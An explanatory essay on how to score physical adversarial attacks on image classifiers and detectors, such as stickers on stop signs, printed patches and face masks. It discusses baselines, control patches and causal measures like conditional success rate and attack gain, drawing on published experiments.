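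The rule doesn't help here because the classifier's errors are random and independent of each other. Even after it classifies a clean photograph correctly, it still has a 20% chance of misclassifying the next photograph.

In practice a test will often include both kinds of error. If p is the chance of an error at a given position, and the perturbation has no effect, the expected conditional success rate is:

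false success rate = Σ p(1 − p) ÷ Σ (1 − p)

The sums run over all positions, with an equal number of pairs at each. The formula assumes that, at any given position, the errors in the two photographs of a pair are independent.

| How often the clean object fails | Raw success rate of a useless perturbation | Conditional success rate of the same perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Always at 20% of positions, never at the others | 20% | 0% |
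| In 20% of photographs at every position | 20% | 20% |
| In 5% of photographs at half the positions, 65% at the others | 35% | 21% |

So the rule removes errors that occur reliably at a given position, but not random ones. In the last row it removes some of the false successes, but a fifth of the remaining pairs still seem to show that the stickers worked.

### Do clean objects fail at random in real tests?

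Cidon and colleagues' two photographs of the water bottle, one labelled correctly and one incorrectly, show that random failures happen. Their data also allow a rough estimate of how much error the rule fails to exclude when two versions of a photograph differ slightly. They used two programs to convert the same exposures of unaltered objects. The classifier was right on 54.75% of the ImageMagick versions and 49.96% of the Photoshop versions, and on only one of the two for 14.11% of the photographs. If the ImageMagick versions are treated as "clean" and the Photoshop versions as "perturbed", these figures give a conditional success rate of about 17%. With the roles reversed, it is about 9%.

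A careful tester would not use two different programs within a pair. Cidon and colleagues also took repeated photographs with the same phone and found much less disagreement than between different phones. Using the same camera and software therefore reduces the disagreement but doesn't eliminate it.

When the classifier labeled a picture differently depending on the phone, its confidence tended to be low for both the right and the wrong labels, which suggests that it was already close to switching. In a noticeable group of exceptions, however, it was very confident with one phone and not with another. High confidence in the clean label therefore makes it more likely, but not certain, that the label will stay the same with another phone.

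Random failure is a poor explanation for the stop-sign results on LISA-CNN. The classifier was right on the clean sign at all 15 positions. If it had a 20% chance of misclassifying each clean photograph, it would get all 15 right only about 3.5% of the time. Its confidence was also high, and when the sign had the art stickers, it chose "Speed Limit 45" every time instead of a mix of wrong labels.

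The evidence for any one position is much weaker. If the classifier misreads the clean sign in 20% of photographs taken from a position, it will still get a single photograph from there right four times out of five. How precisely an overall rate can be estimated from 15 positions is a separate statistical question.

Eykholt and colleagues were probably right that the stickers caused the errors, at least on LISA-CNN. The classifier labelled every unaltered sign correctly, and it repeatedly gave the stickered signs the target label. Their rule alone would not support this conclusion, because it would not have excluded random errors if there had been any.

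### Three ways to catch random failures

The most direct check is to compare clean photographs with other clean photographs. This is a negative control, a comparison that leaves out the perturbation, so any measured effect must come from something else. The tester photographs the clean sign, walks up to it and handles it as if attaching a sticker, then returns to the camera and photographs it again after the usual delay. The tester then uses the second photograph in the formula in place of the perturbed one.

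In the example with 20% random failures, this control would give a "success rate" of about 20%, so the same figure for the stickers would not show that they had any effect. If the control gave 2% and the stickers 80%, random failure could explain very little of the result. The second clean photograph has to follow the same handling and delay as the photograph with the stickers, because two clean photographs taken in quick succession would miss errors that a nudged tripod or a passing cloud could cause.

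The drive-by test nearly included such a control. Eykholt and colleagues recorded two consecutive videos of the clean stop sign, and LISA-CNN recognised it in every sampled frame of both. Treating one video as the clean reference and the other as the perturbed one would therefore give a false success rate of zero.

Repeated captures also give an error rate for each position instead of a single right or wrong answer. If the classifier recognises the clean sign in 8 of 10 photographs and the perturbed sign in 1 of 10, the tester can use both rates. A tester could also accept a position only if all 10 clean photographs are classified correctly. A position with a 20% error rate would then pass about 11% of the time, compared with 80% if only one photograph were taken. However, such a strict filter excludes most of the difficult conditions, so the result applies only to easy ones. Photographs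 taken in quick succession may also share the same error, so ten of them can provide less information than ten taken separately.

The perturbed object also needs repeat photographs. For the altered Right Turn sign at 5 feet and 30 degrees, LISA-CNN's two highest-scoring classes were "stop" and "yield", at 13% each. That position counted as a success because "stop" was the target, but "yield" could easily have scored higher in a second photograph.

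The third safeguard, counting only the target label, needs no extra photographs. If LISA-CNN's random errors were spread evenly among its 16 wrong labels, a sign misclassified in 20% of photographs would receive the target label in only 1.25%. But the errors may be concentrated among the labels of similar-looking signs. At the four positions where the altered Right Turn sign did not receive the target label, LISA-CNN labelled it "added lane" three times and "yield" once. Added Lane, like Right Turn, is a warning sign.

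Inception-v3 labelled a coffee mug with a sticker on it "cash machine" at 10 of 14 positions, a mistake few people would expect poor light or an awkward angle to cause. At the other four positions, all at least 24 inches away, it output "pitcher", which is a plausible mistake for a distant mug without a sticker. Eykholt and colleagues report no photographs of the clean mug, so the 100% untargeted rate has no baseline. The targeted rate of 71.4% is lower but is better evidence of the sticker's effect.

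### What else differed between the photographs

A matched pair controls only the conditions that the tester matches. Eykholt and colleagues matched distance and angle but did not explicitly control the light, which ranged from indoor to outdoor. At a given position, the sign with stickers may have been brighter or darker than the clean one. Light alone is unlikely to have produced "Speed Limit 45" fifteen times in a row. But the test can't show whether the stickers work better or worse at dusk, because light was not a separate condition.

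They also cropped every picture by hand, so that the sign sat in the frame as it did in the clean images they used to design the perturbation. A car would have to find and crop the sign itself, probably less neatly. They later repeated the test of the art stickers with partly random crops that always contained most or all of the sign.

| Art stickers on the stop sign | Cropped by hand | Partly random crop (average) |
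|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN, target label | 100% | 70% |
| LISA-CNN, any wrong label | 100% | 90% |
| GTSRB-CNN, target label | 80% | 60% |
| GTSRB-CNN, any wrong label | 87% | 100% |

The target label became less common for both classifiers, as one would expect if the stickers work best when they appear where the designers planned. But GTSRB-CNN made *more* errors of any kind with the looser crops. The stickers may have pushed the sign towards several wrong labels, or the bad crops may have caused some errors on their own. Cropping the clean photographs in the same random way would have helped to separate these explanations, but the paper gives no clean results for the random crops. (It doesn't say how many pictures this test used either, so the rise from 87% to 100% could be chance.)

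Comparing the unaltered sign with a stickered one shows the effect of the stickers as a whole, including any effect from covering part of the lettering. None of the comparisons used a harmless sticker of the same size in the same place, so they can't show how much of the effect came from the computed design.

For the posters, the researchers used a closer comparison, a full-size printout of the unaltered sign. According to the earlier version of the paper, they photographed this printout for each experiment, and the classifier always recognised it. This rules out the printer and the printing paper as the cause of the errors.

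That version also describes how the researchers adjusted the stickers during the work. White areas on ordinary paper came out too dark in the photographs, so they switched to photo paper. At steep angles and long distances, resizing the photographs mixed the stickers' colours with those of the surrounding sign, so they made the stickers larger. These changes were sensible, but the reported rates are therefore for stickers already tuned for this kind of photograph. Testing from new camera positions chosen after the last adjustment would have given a fairer estimate of how well the stickers work elsewhere.

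In the drive-by videos, even distance and angle match only roughly between clean and perturbed frames. At 20 miles an hour, a car covers about 29 feet a second. If the phone recorded 30 frames a second, a common setting, the sampled frames were nearly 10 feet apart, and the closest clean frame could be 5 feet nearer to the sign or farther from it than the perturbed frame it is paired with. A 5-foot difference hardly matters at 200 feet, but at 10 feet it can make the sign appear at least 50% larger in one frame than in the other.

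This mismatch did not affect the score in the LISA-CNN test, because the classifier recognised the clean sign in every frame. If a classifier sometimes missed the clean sign, the score would depend on how the tester paired the frames. Pairing them by measured distance from the sign would be safer than pairing them by frame number, especially in the last few feet, where the art stickers stopped working. LISA-CNN classified the sign with art stickers correctly only in frames where the car was less than about 5 feet away.

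## Which score separates the perturbation's effect from that of the conditions?

After photographing a sign with and without stickers under every combination of lighting, distance and viewpoint, a tester must summarize the results as a score. Researchers use several scores, and two of them can lead to opposite conclusions about whether dim light makes the stickers more dangerous. Defining what it means for stickers to cause an error helps explain why.

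The stickers cause an error if the classifier would be right without them but is wrong with them. Checking this directly would take two photographs of the sign at the same moment in the same condition cell, one with the stickers and one without, but the camera can record only one of them. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) describes it for companies that test a new version of a website on some of their users. If a user leaves after seeing the new version, the company can't know whether the same user would have stayed with the old one.

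A matched pair comes close to showing how the classifier does with and without the perturbation under the same conditions. The match is never perfect, but it is simplest to start by assuming it is. A pair is "broken" if the classifier gets only the perturbed photograph wrong, and "rescued" if it gets only the clean one wrong.

### Three scores and what they estimate

The three main scores combine the four possible outcomes of a pair in different ways:

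- raw success rate = (broken + both wrong) ÷ all pairs
- conditional success rate = broken ÷ (both right + broken)
- attack gain = (broken − rescued) ÷ all pairs

The raw success rate estimates how often the classifier fails on the perturbed object, whatever the cause. That is enough for someone who only wants to know how often a car will misread a sign with stickers on it.

The conditional success rate, which Eykholt and colleagues used, estimates how often the stickers turn a correct answer into a wrong one. It covers only the pairs in which the classifier gets the clean photograph right, so it leaves out pairs in which the stickers correct a wrong answer. A cell where the classifier often fails on the clean sign therefore contributes few pairs to the overall figure.

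The attack gain is the failure rate with the perturbation minus the failure rate without it. Pairs that are wrong both ways add equally to both rates, so the gain equals the share of pairs broken minus the share rescued. Stickers that break 30 pairs in 100 and rescue 10 have a gain of 20 percentage points, the same as stickers that break 20 and rescue none.

A perturbation can do both because it may act in more than one way. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) gives the example of a cancer treatment that helps patients through its therapeutic effect but harms them through severe side effects. Similarly, a patch might hide part of a sign's lettering and also cause the camera to set a better exposure, and the gain measures only the net effect.

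The conditional success rate and the attack gain both use the clean object as the reference. A tester could instead use the object with a control patch, which is a harmless covering of the same size in the same place. This would separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the object.

### Scoring the same 200 pairs

Imagine a test with 100 matched pairs in bright light and 100 in dim light.

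| | Both right | Broken | Rescued | Both wrong | Raw success rate | Conditional success rate | Attack gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright light | 70 | 25 | 0 | 5 | 30% | 26.3% | 25 points |
| Dim light | 20 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 70% | 60% | 20 points |
| All pairs | 90 | 55 | 10 | 45 | 50% | 37.9% | 22.5 points |

In dim light the classifier gets 50 of the 100 clean photographs right. It misclassifies the stickered counterparts of 30 of those 50, so the conditional success rate is 60%. Overall, it gets 70 of the 100 stickered photographs wrong, compared with 50 of the clean ones, so the gain is 20 percentage points.

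The classifier is more than twice as vulnerable in dim light as in bright light when measured by the conditional success rate, but slightly less vulnerable when measured by the attack gain. Both results are correct because the two scores measure different things.

The conditional success rate is the probability that adding stickers makes the classifier fail on a sign it otherwise reads correctly. This probability is higher in dim light. The gain is the net number of extra errors that stickers cause across 100 signs, including those the classifier already misreads. In dim light the classifier misreads 50 signs without stickers, so stickers can add at most 50 errors, compared with 95 in bright light. The 10 rescued pairs further lower the gain in dim light.

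To test whether dim light makes a classifier less resistant to stickers, an engineer should use the conditional success rate. The gain is more useful to a city that can afford to clean stickers off signs on only its well-lit roads or only its badly lit ones, because it shows that cleaning 100 signs would prevent 25 errors on the well-lit roads and 20 on the others.

An accident investigator whose classifier has misread a stickered sign wants to know whether it would have read the sign correctly without the stickers. In bright light, 25 of the 30 errors on stickered signs are in broken pairs, so the chance that it would have is 83%. In dim light, the figure is 30 out of 70, or 43%. Although stickers are more likely to spoil a correct answer in dim light, an error there is less likely to be due to the stickers.

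*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) names and formally defines these quantities. The investigator's figure is a probability of necessity, the chance that the outcome would not have happened without the cause. If the pairs are perfect, the conditional success rate is a probability of sufficiency, the chance that adding the cause would produce the outcome where it was absent. The share of all pairs that are broken is the probability of both necessity and sufficiency. This share equals the gain only if the perturbation never rescues a photograph, an assumption that epidemiologists call "no prevention".

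According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often held someone responsible for a harm if exposure more than doubled its rate. They show that, without confounding, such an increase makes the probability of necessity more than one-half. In the example, stickers multiply the error rate by 6 in bright light but only by 1.4 in dim light, so an error in dim light would not pass the courts' test.

### What imperfect pairs leave uncertain

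The two photographs in a real pair have different sensor noise and slightly different light, so some pairs look broken or rescued by chance. In an example from Kallus, all four outcomes are equally common, so the average effect is zero even though a quarter of the individuals are worse off. With 100 pairs, that would mean 25 with each outcome, a gain of zero and a conditional success rate of 50%.

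A sticker with no effect could produce this result if the classifier gets half of all photographs right at random. So could a sticker that causes an error in a quarter of the pairs and corrects one in another quarter. More pairs of the same kind would not show which sticker the tester has.

The gain depends only on the failure rates with and without the perturbation, so a tester could calculate it even from unpaired photographs taken under the same conditions. In the earlier example, where the stickers had no effect and 20% of classifications were random errors, the conditional success rate was about 20%, but the gain would be about zero.

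The two failure rates also limit the share of photographs that the perturbation could have broken, meaning changed from correctly to incorrectly classified. In dim light, the classifier fails on 50% of clean photographs and 70% of stickered ones. The stickers must therefore break at least 20% of photographs, which is the rise in the failure rate, and at most 50%, which is the share classified correctly without them. Dividing both limits by that 50% puts the chance that the stickers spoil a correct answer between 40% and 100%.

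For bright light, the same calculation gives 26% to 32%. The two ranges don't overlap, so in this example dim light makes a correct answer easier to spoil, however much random noise affects the pairing. (With only 100 pairs for each kind of light, the failure rates are themselves uncertain, which widens both ranges.)

Kallus proves that these are the tightest limits that the two failure rates allow, and that dividing the data by measured characteristics can narrow them. For example, pooling the bright and dim photographs would show only that the stickers cause the classifier to fail on between 22.5% and 50% of them. Calculating the limits separately for bright and dim light and then averaging them narrows the range to between 22.5% and 40%.

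The uncertainty disappears if the classifier always gets the clean object right. Every error on the perturbed object is then a broken pair, and the three scores are equal. LISA-CNN did get every clean object right in Eykholt and colleagues' tests.

For less tidy data, epidemiologists have a measure called the relative difference, which Tian and Pearl also discuss:

relative difference = attack gain ÷ share of clean photographs that the classifier gets right

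In the example, this score is 26.3% in bright light and 40% in dim light. Unlike the conditional success rate, it averages about zero for a useless sticker, however often the classifier fails at random. It also accounts for how many clean photographs the classifier got right, which the gain does not. But it still measures only the net effect, and it becomes very unstable when the classifier gets few clean photographs right. If only 2 in 100 are right, one more error on the perturbed object changes the score by 50 percentage points.

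### Averaging over many conditions

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero proposed a version of the attack gain for tests that cover many conditions. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero calculate the gain for each condition and then take the average:

S(P, E) = (1 ÷ |E|) × Σ (f∅,e − fP,e) ÷ n

P is the patch, and E is the set of |E| conditions tested. In the n frames for each condition e, the detector finds the bare object f∅,e times and the object with the patch in place fP,e times. The sum runs over all the conditions. A patch scores 1 if the detector always finds the bare object and never finds it with the patch in place. A negative score means the patch helped the detector.

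In the vase test, which covered 20 conditions with 500 frames each, three adversarial patches scored 0.536, 0.424 and 0.135. Even a patch that hid the vase every time would have scored about 0.78 rather than 1, because the detector found the bare vase in only 78% of the frames.

They acknowledge that a low score can mean either a poor patch or a poor baseline. Two results for their highest-scoring patch illustrate the problem. Under a halogen bulb with the vase 15 inches from the mounting sheet, the detector found the bare vase in 298 of 500 frames and never found it behind the patch, for a score of 0.60. In one LED set-up, the detector found the bare vase in all 500 frames and still found it in 247 with the patch up, for a score of 0.51. The scores are close, although the patch hid the vase every time in the first set-up and about half the time in the second.

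Small decisions about counting also affected the ranking. In one condition with the second-best patch, the detector reported the vase 955 times in 500 frames because it put two boxes around the same vase. That condition contributed −1.91 to the average, although a difference between two shares can't be lower than −1. The bare vase was also photographed only at the centre of the scene, and those results were reused as the baseline for the ten conditions with the vase and patch to the right.

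Recalculating the scores from the published counts, using only the ten central conditions and counting each frame at most once, gives about 0.60 for the patch that originally came second and 0.58 for the one that came first. The original ranking therefore depends on how the researchers counted detections and chose baselines, though the difference is too small to show that the runner-up is better.

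*AdvScene* avoids a single average and reports results for bins, which are groups of views with similar conditions, such as a range of distances and angles. For each bin it defines:

attack gain = failure rate with the patch − failure rate without the patch

It reports the gain for untargeted attacks on classifiers and for attacks that make a detector miss an object, because difficult views can cause both kinds of failure without a patch. For targeted attacks, it reports the raw success rate.

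This is reasonable when the target is one of 1,000 unrelated labels, but riskier for road signs. If a classifier labels 12% of clean stop signs "yield" in dim light, and 40% of stop signs with a sticker designed to produce "yield", the sticker has added 28 percentage points. Subtracting the share of clean photographs that receive the target label would correct this, and needs no extra photographs if the tester already has clean ones.

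A bin in *AdvScene* can also contain views from many scenes. At 3 metres, the classifier might recognise the clean object in nearly every view of one scene and almost none of another. The bin's gain is an average over both scenes, so it has the same weakness as an average over conditions.

### When dim light and a sticker are both causes

So far, each broken pair has counted as an error caused by the stickers. That is still true in dim light, but the light may also have been a cause.

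A classifier's decision boundary is the point at which two labels tie for the highest score. Imagine that in bright light the score for "stop" is 50 points ahead of the next label. Dim light reduces the lead by 30 points, and so does a sticker. With either one alone, "stop" is still 20 points ahead and the classifier is right. With both, "stop" is 10 points behind and the classifier is wrong. (Real scores rarely add up so neatly.)

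Either removing the sticker or switching on a lamp would prevent this error. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes cases like this in terms of sufficient causes, which are sets of conditions that together produce an outcome, and component causes, which are the individual conditions in each set. Here, the sticker and dim light are component causes in the same sufficient cause.

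We can't meaningfully say what percentage of such an error is due to the sticker. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 article on genetics, explains why with the example of two people building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't determine how much of the wall each person built by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks.

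Failure rates over many photographs run into the same problem. Suppose a classifier gets these shares of photographs wrong:

| | Clean sign | Sign with sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Bright light | 5% | 10% |
| Dim light | 15% | 80% |

The failure rate rises by 75 percentage points between a clean sign in bright light and a stickered sign in dim light. If we add the sticker first, it accounts for 5 of these points and dimming the light accounts for 70. If we dim the light first, that accounts for 10 and the sticker for 65. The photographs give us no reason to prefer either order. We could average the two and assign 35 points to the sticker, but that would only be a convention.

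Counting how many errors we could prevent by removing each cause doesn't solve the problem either. *On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) describes a hypothetical group with 35 cases of a disease whose causes are smoking and asbestos. Removing smoking would prevent 30 cases, and removing asbestos would prevent 25. These add up to 55, more than the total number of cases, because 21 cases need both causes and are counted twice.

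The percentages attributed to separate causes may not sum to the percentage attributed to them together, even if nobody has both exposures. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example where the shares for two exposures are 16.7% and 37.5%, which sum to 54%, but the two together account for only about 44% of the disease. So if lighting is reported to have caused 40% of a classifier's errors and stickers 50%, it doesn't follow that something else caused the remaining 10%.

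*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* describes a scheme whose shares do add up to 100%, because it gives the interaction its own share. Suppose we apply it by analogy to the stickered sign in dim light, where the classifier gets 80 of 100 photographs wrong. It assigns 5 errors to the background, 5 to the sticker alone, 10 to dim light alone and 60 to the two together. This is more informative than a forced split, but it doesn't divide the 60 errors between the sticker and the light. It also needs assumptions that a test may not meet. In the 200-pair example, the interaction's share would be −5 errors, and a negative share has no sensible meaning.

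### Interaction depends on the scale

An interaction is a case in which the size of the perturbation's effect depends on the capture conditions. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives a formula for the additive scale, which compares differences between rates:

additive interaction = rate with both − rate with only the first − rate with only the second + rate with neither

For the classifier in the table above, this is 80 − 10 − 15 + 5, or 60 points, so the sticker and dim light together add far more errors than the sum of their separate effects. For the 200 pairs, it is 70 − 30 − 50 + 5, or −5 points, so the sticker adds slightly fewer errors in dim light than in bright light.

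The same trials paper gives formulas for ratios of rates and of odds, where the odds are the share of errors divided by the share of correct answers. In the 200-pair example, the choice of measure determines whether the stickers have a larger effect in bright or dim light.

| Effect of the stickers | Bright light | Dim light | Larger in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points added to the error rate | 25 | 20 | bright light |
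| Error rate multiplied by | 6 | 1.4 | bright light |
| Odds of an error multiplied by | 8.1 | 2.3 | bright light |
| Net share of correct answers lost | 26.3% | 40% | dim light |

All four rows use the same photographs. Readers can't check a claim that "dim light strengthens the attack" or "dim light weakens it" without more information.

*Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors* notes that guidelines for health research recommend reporting interaction on both the additive and the multiplicative scale. Health researchers consider the additive scale more relevant for prevention because it shows where a treatment would help the most people. The same reasoning supports using the attack gain to decide where to deploy a defence, but not to judge how easily stickers turn a correct classification into a wrong one.

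Interaction also makes an overall score depend on the mix of conditions. Rothman and Greenland point out that the strength of a component cause depends on how common the causes it acts with are. The sticker that raises the error rate from 5% to 10% in bright light and from 15% to 80% in dim light raises the overall rate by 11 points if a tenth of the photographs are in dim light, and by 59 points if nine-tenths are. Lewontin similarly criticizes analyses that divide variation between genes and environment, because their results describe one population in one range of environments and can change completely in another. He recommends studying the full table of outcomes for each combination of genes and environment, which for a perturbation means reporting every condition cell.

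Pairs that are misclassified both with and without the perturbation raise a further difficulty. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* discusses Greenland and Robins's distinction between excess cases, which would not have occurred without the exposure, and etiologic cases, in which the exposure played a causal part. The two can differ because one person may have several complete sets of causes, each enough to produce the disease, as *Sufficient component cause simulations* explains.

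Suppose a classifier labels a clean stop sign "yield" in dim light and the stickered sign "Speed Limit 45". Both labels are wrong, so this pair adds nothing to the untargeted gain, and the conditional success rate leaves it out. But the sticker changed the label, and a car might react differently to a speed limit than to a yield sign. Recording the predicted labels, or at least counting how often the target label appears with and without the sticker, would keep this information.

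### Comparing classifiers with different baselines

Researchers often want to know which of two classifiers resists a perturbation better. If the classifiers differ in how often they recognise the clean object, both the conditional success rate and the gain can make the less resistant one look better.

Two hypothetical classifiers, A and B, are tested on the same 100 matched pairs of photographs, 50 taken in easy conditions and 50 in hard ones. Without stickers, A recognises the sign in every pair, while B recognises it only in the easy pairs. With stickers, A fails on 5 easy pairs and 25 hard ones, while B fails on 10 easy pairs and all 50 hard ones.

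| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 40 |
| Broken | 30 | 10 |
| Rescued | 0 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 50 |
| Conditional success rate | 30% | 20% |
| Attack gain | 30 points | 10 points |
| Conditional success rate on pairs where both recognise the clean sign | 10% | 20% |

B appears more resistant by both scores, although A classifies the stickered sign correctly more often in both easy and hard conditions. The conditional success rate for A includes the hard pairs, where stickers work best, while the rate for B excludes them because B misclassified the sign even without stickers. The gain is smaller for B because B had fewer correct classifications that the stickers could change. A classifier that labels every picture "yield" would have a gain of zero on stop signs.

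Baselines can realistically differ this much. On the clean, automatically exposed screen photographs described earlier, ResNet-50 was right 32% of the time and DINOv2-g 84%. If someone added stickers to those pictures, ResNet-50's conditional success rate would cover about a third of them and DINOv2-g's would cover most of them. The same problem arises in evaluating a defence that makes a classifier less accurate on clean objects, because the loss of accuracy can look like resistance to the attack.

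One remedy is to report the share of pairs that a classifier gets right both with and without the perturbation, which is 70% for A and 40% for B. The denominator is the same for both classifiers, and failing on clean photographs can't raise the share. But the share combines general accuracy with resistance to stickers, so a high figure could come mainly from being good at recognising signs.

Another option is to compare the classifiers only on pairs where both recognise the clean object. In the example, these are the 50 easy pairs, and the stickers make A fail on 10% of them and B on 20%. This separates resistance to the stickers from general accuracy, but it leaves out the hard conditions. With ResNet-50 and DINOv2-g, the common subset could contain at most 32% of the pictures, and each classifier added to the comparison could shrink it further. Random failures also still affect the score,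 because if a classifier is often right by luck, the subset will include pairs whose second photograph it is likely to get wrong.

Publishing all four counts for each classifier in each condition cell is most useful, because readers can then calculate the score that suits their question or weight the cells to match the conditions they care about. Finding the common subset also requires the result for each pair, since the totals don't show which pairs both classifiers got right.

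If space is short, a report can give the number of pairs and the three scores for each cell instead of the four counts. Readers can work out the counts from these as long as the classifier gets at least one clean photograph in the cell right. In the 200-pair example, the raw rate in dim light is 70% and the gain is 20 points, so the classifier failed on 50 of the 100 clean photographs. The conditional success rate of 60% applies to the other 50 pairs, so 30 were broken and 20 were right both ways. The raw rate means that the classifier failed on 70 perturbed photographs. Subtracting the 30 broken pairs leaves 40 that were wrong both ways, and the remaining 10 pairs were rescued.

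## Was it the adversarial pattern, or would any covering have done the same?

A patch on an object changes the photograph in several ways, and only some of them depend on the pattern printed on it. The patch hides whatever is underneath, adds edges, and may be brighter or glossier than the surface around it. A projected pattern also brightens the object. Comparing a clean stop sign with a stickered one measures all these effects together. If blank paper over the same part of the sign would also have made the classifier output "yield", the attacker's computed pattern wasn't needed to cause the error.

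To separate the two effects, a tester photographs the object a third time, with a control patch in place of the adversarial one. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 5% of the clean photographs, 30% of those with the control patch and 70% of those with the adversarial patch. The covering then adds 25 percentage points to the error rate, and the pattern adds another 40.

Errors caused by covering part of an object have to be counted before those caused by the printed pattern, because nobody can add the pattern without covering something. A sticker and dim light have no such fixed order, so dividing errors between them is arbitrary. The split between covering and pattern still depends on which control the tester chooses.

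### What each control rules out

| Control | Explanation it can rule out | What still differs from the adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|
| White paper | Hiding part of the object was enough | Brightness, colour and all printed detail |
| Grey patch, matched in average brightness | Hiding part of the object and changing its brightness was enough | Colour and all printed detail |
| Random noise | Any busy pattern would do | The mix of colours and the size of the details |
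| The adversarial pattern, cut into squares and shuffled | The colours, ink and paper were enough | The arrangement, plus new edges between the squares |
| Plain projected light | Brightening the scene was enough | The colour and pattern of the light |
| A photograph of the target object | Any picture of the target would do | The computed design |

Random noise is a common control, but from far enough away its dots merge and the patch photographs as nearly plain grey. An adversarial pattern with larger blobs keeps its detail at the same distance, so the noise should have about the same grain as the adversarial pattern. Shuffling fairly large squares of the adversarial pattern also avoids this problem and keeps the colours the same. Some testers use two controls. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), for example, compares patches shown on a screen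 with both random noise and a blank black screen.

An ordinary picture of the target object might also change a classifier's output, because a photograph that contains two objects has two reasonable labels. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) tested this for ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial Patch*. Their patch makes a classifier output "toaster" when it lies next to another object, such as a banana. They pasted the patch and a picture of a real toaster into 400 random pictures at each of several sizes, and the toaster picture was much less effective. They made this comparison only on image files and did not test a printed toaster picture against their printed patch.

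Blank coverings can also change a classifier's output. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes a test in which researchers blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm. A ResNet-50 classifier switched to labels such as "crossword puzzle" and "jigsaw puzzle", apparently because the black squares formed a grid. A vision transformer kept the original label or chose a reasonable one. The original study, *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), found much the same when the black was replaced with the average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each picture or a random colour for each pixel.

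The colour of a covering can also push a classifier towards a particular wrong label. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), blacking out parts of a picture of a prairie grouse often made the classifier output "black grouse". In the same study, classifiers trained on pictures with some areas replaced by grey handled grey very well. A grey control patch would do almost no harm to such a classifier, so a tester would blame the adversarial pattern for damage that any unfamiliar covering might have done.

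These studies usually masked many parts of an image file, so a single patch on a real object may have a smaller effect. Still, they are a good reason to use more than one control.

*Adversarial Mask* (2021) shows how much the choice of covering can matter. It tested face masks printed with a computed pattern on a face recogniser, which compares a face with stored faces instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. Thirty people each walked down a corridor in front of a camera seven times, wearing something different each time.

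| Mask worn | Frames in which the system recognised the person |
|---|---|
| None | 74.8% |
| Ordinary blue mask | 53.0% |
| Random colours | 54.8% |
| Lower half of a man's face | 30.9% |
| Lower half of a woman's face | 28.4% |
| Adversarial pattern on fabric | 5.7% |
| Adversarial pattern on paper | 4.6% |

The researchers included the printed faces because the computed pattern looked like a face. The fabric mask with the computed pattern lowered recognition by 69 points compared with no mask. An ordinary mask accounts for about 22 of these points, and switching to a mask printed with a woman's face accounts for another 25, which leaves about 23 for the computed pattern. If random colours had been the only control, the researchers would have attributed 49 points to the pattern.

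### The vase experiment

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero built their experiment around comparisons of this kind, using the YOLOv2 object detector and a green vase. They placed a sheet of Plexiglas 5 inches in front of a camera, with the vase behind it, and put 2-inch-square patches on the sheet.

They varied three conditions:

- the distance from the vase to the sheet (1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 inches)
- the placement (central or slightly to the right)
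- the bulb (halogen or LED)

This gave 20 combinations. In each, they tested three adversarial patches and a square of white office paper, recording 500 frames per scene. They kept exposure, white balance and focus fixed so the white paper couldn't make the camera darken the rest of the picture. They gave each bulb 30 seconds to warm up and left each patch untouched while they switched bulbs.

All three adversarial patches came from the same general method, which lowers the detector's scores for the vase. Two lowered the product of two scores, one for whether the box contains any object and one for whether that object is a vase. The third lowered only the first score. The table gives the published average attack gains, measured against the bare vase, and then the same results measured against white paper.

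| Patch | Published score, against the bare vase | Recalculated, against white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores, pictures from two collections | 0.536 | 0.295 |
| Both scores, ImageNet pictures | 0.424 | 0.183 |
| Object score only, ImageNet pictures | 0.135 | −0.106 |
| White paper | 0.241 | 0 |

Blank white paper achieved 45% of the best patch's score. The weakest adversarial patch hid the vase less often than the blank paper did, although its positive published score suggests that it works a little.

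Subtracting the white-paper score also removes a flaw in the original comparison, in which the researchers reused the bare vase's results from the central position for the other position. The bare-vase score cancels out, and they filmed the white paper in both positions.

It doesn't correct the second-best patch's 955 detections in 500 frames. Counting each frame at most once raises that patch's published score from 0.424 to 0.469, and its advantage over white paper from 0.183 to 0.229. Reporting double detections separately, as *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (2022) does, avoids the problem.

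The two comparisons differ even more than the averages show. For each distance, the next table combines both bulbs and both placements, except for the bare vase, which has only the central placement.

| Vase to sheet | Bare vase found | Found behind white paper | Found behind the best patch | Best patch's effect, against the bare vase | Best patch's effect, against white paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
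| 1 inch | 18% | 99% | 21% | −3 points | 78 points |
| 5 inches | 90% | 91% | 38% | 52 points | 52 points |
| 10 inches | 100% | 48% | 37% | 63 points | 11 points |
| 15 inches | 80% | 25% | 24% | 56 points | 1 point |
| 20 inches | 100% | 6% | 0% | 100 points | 6 points |

The best patch was most effective at 20 inches and useless at 1 inch when compared with the bare vase, but compared with white paper, it was most effective at 1 inch and added almost nothing at 15 or 20 inches.

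Geometry explains the results at the longer distances in the table. The patch stayed 5 inches from the camera while the vase moved back, so it hid more of the vase. A 2-inch patch hides a strip about 2.4 inches wide when the vase is 1 inch behind the sheet, and 10 inches wide when it is 20 inches behind. The researchers also suspected that the patches were hiding most of the vase at the longer distances. In 7 of the 20 conditions, the detector never found the vase behind white paper, so no pattern could have done better.

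This set-up is therefore a poor guide to how a sticker's effect changes with distance, because a sticker on a stop sign covers the same share of the sign however far away the camera is. A sticker test needs photographs of the control patch at every distance, since the patch's effect can range from almost none to nearly total.

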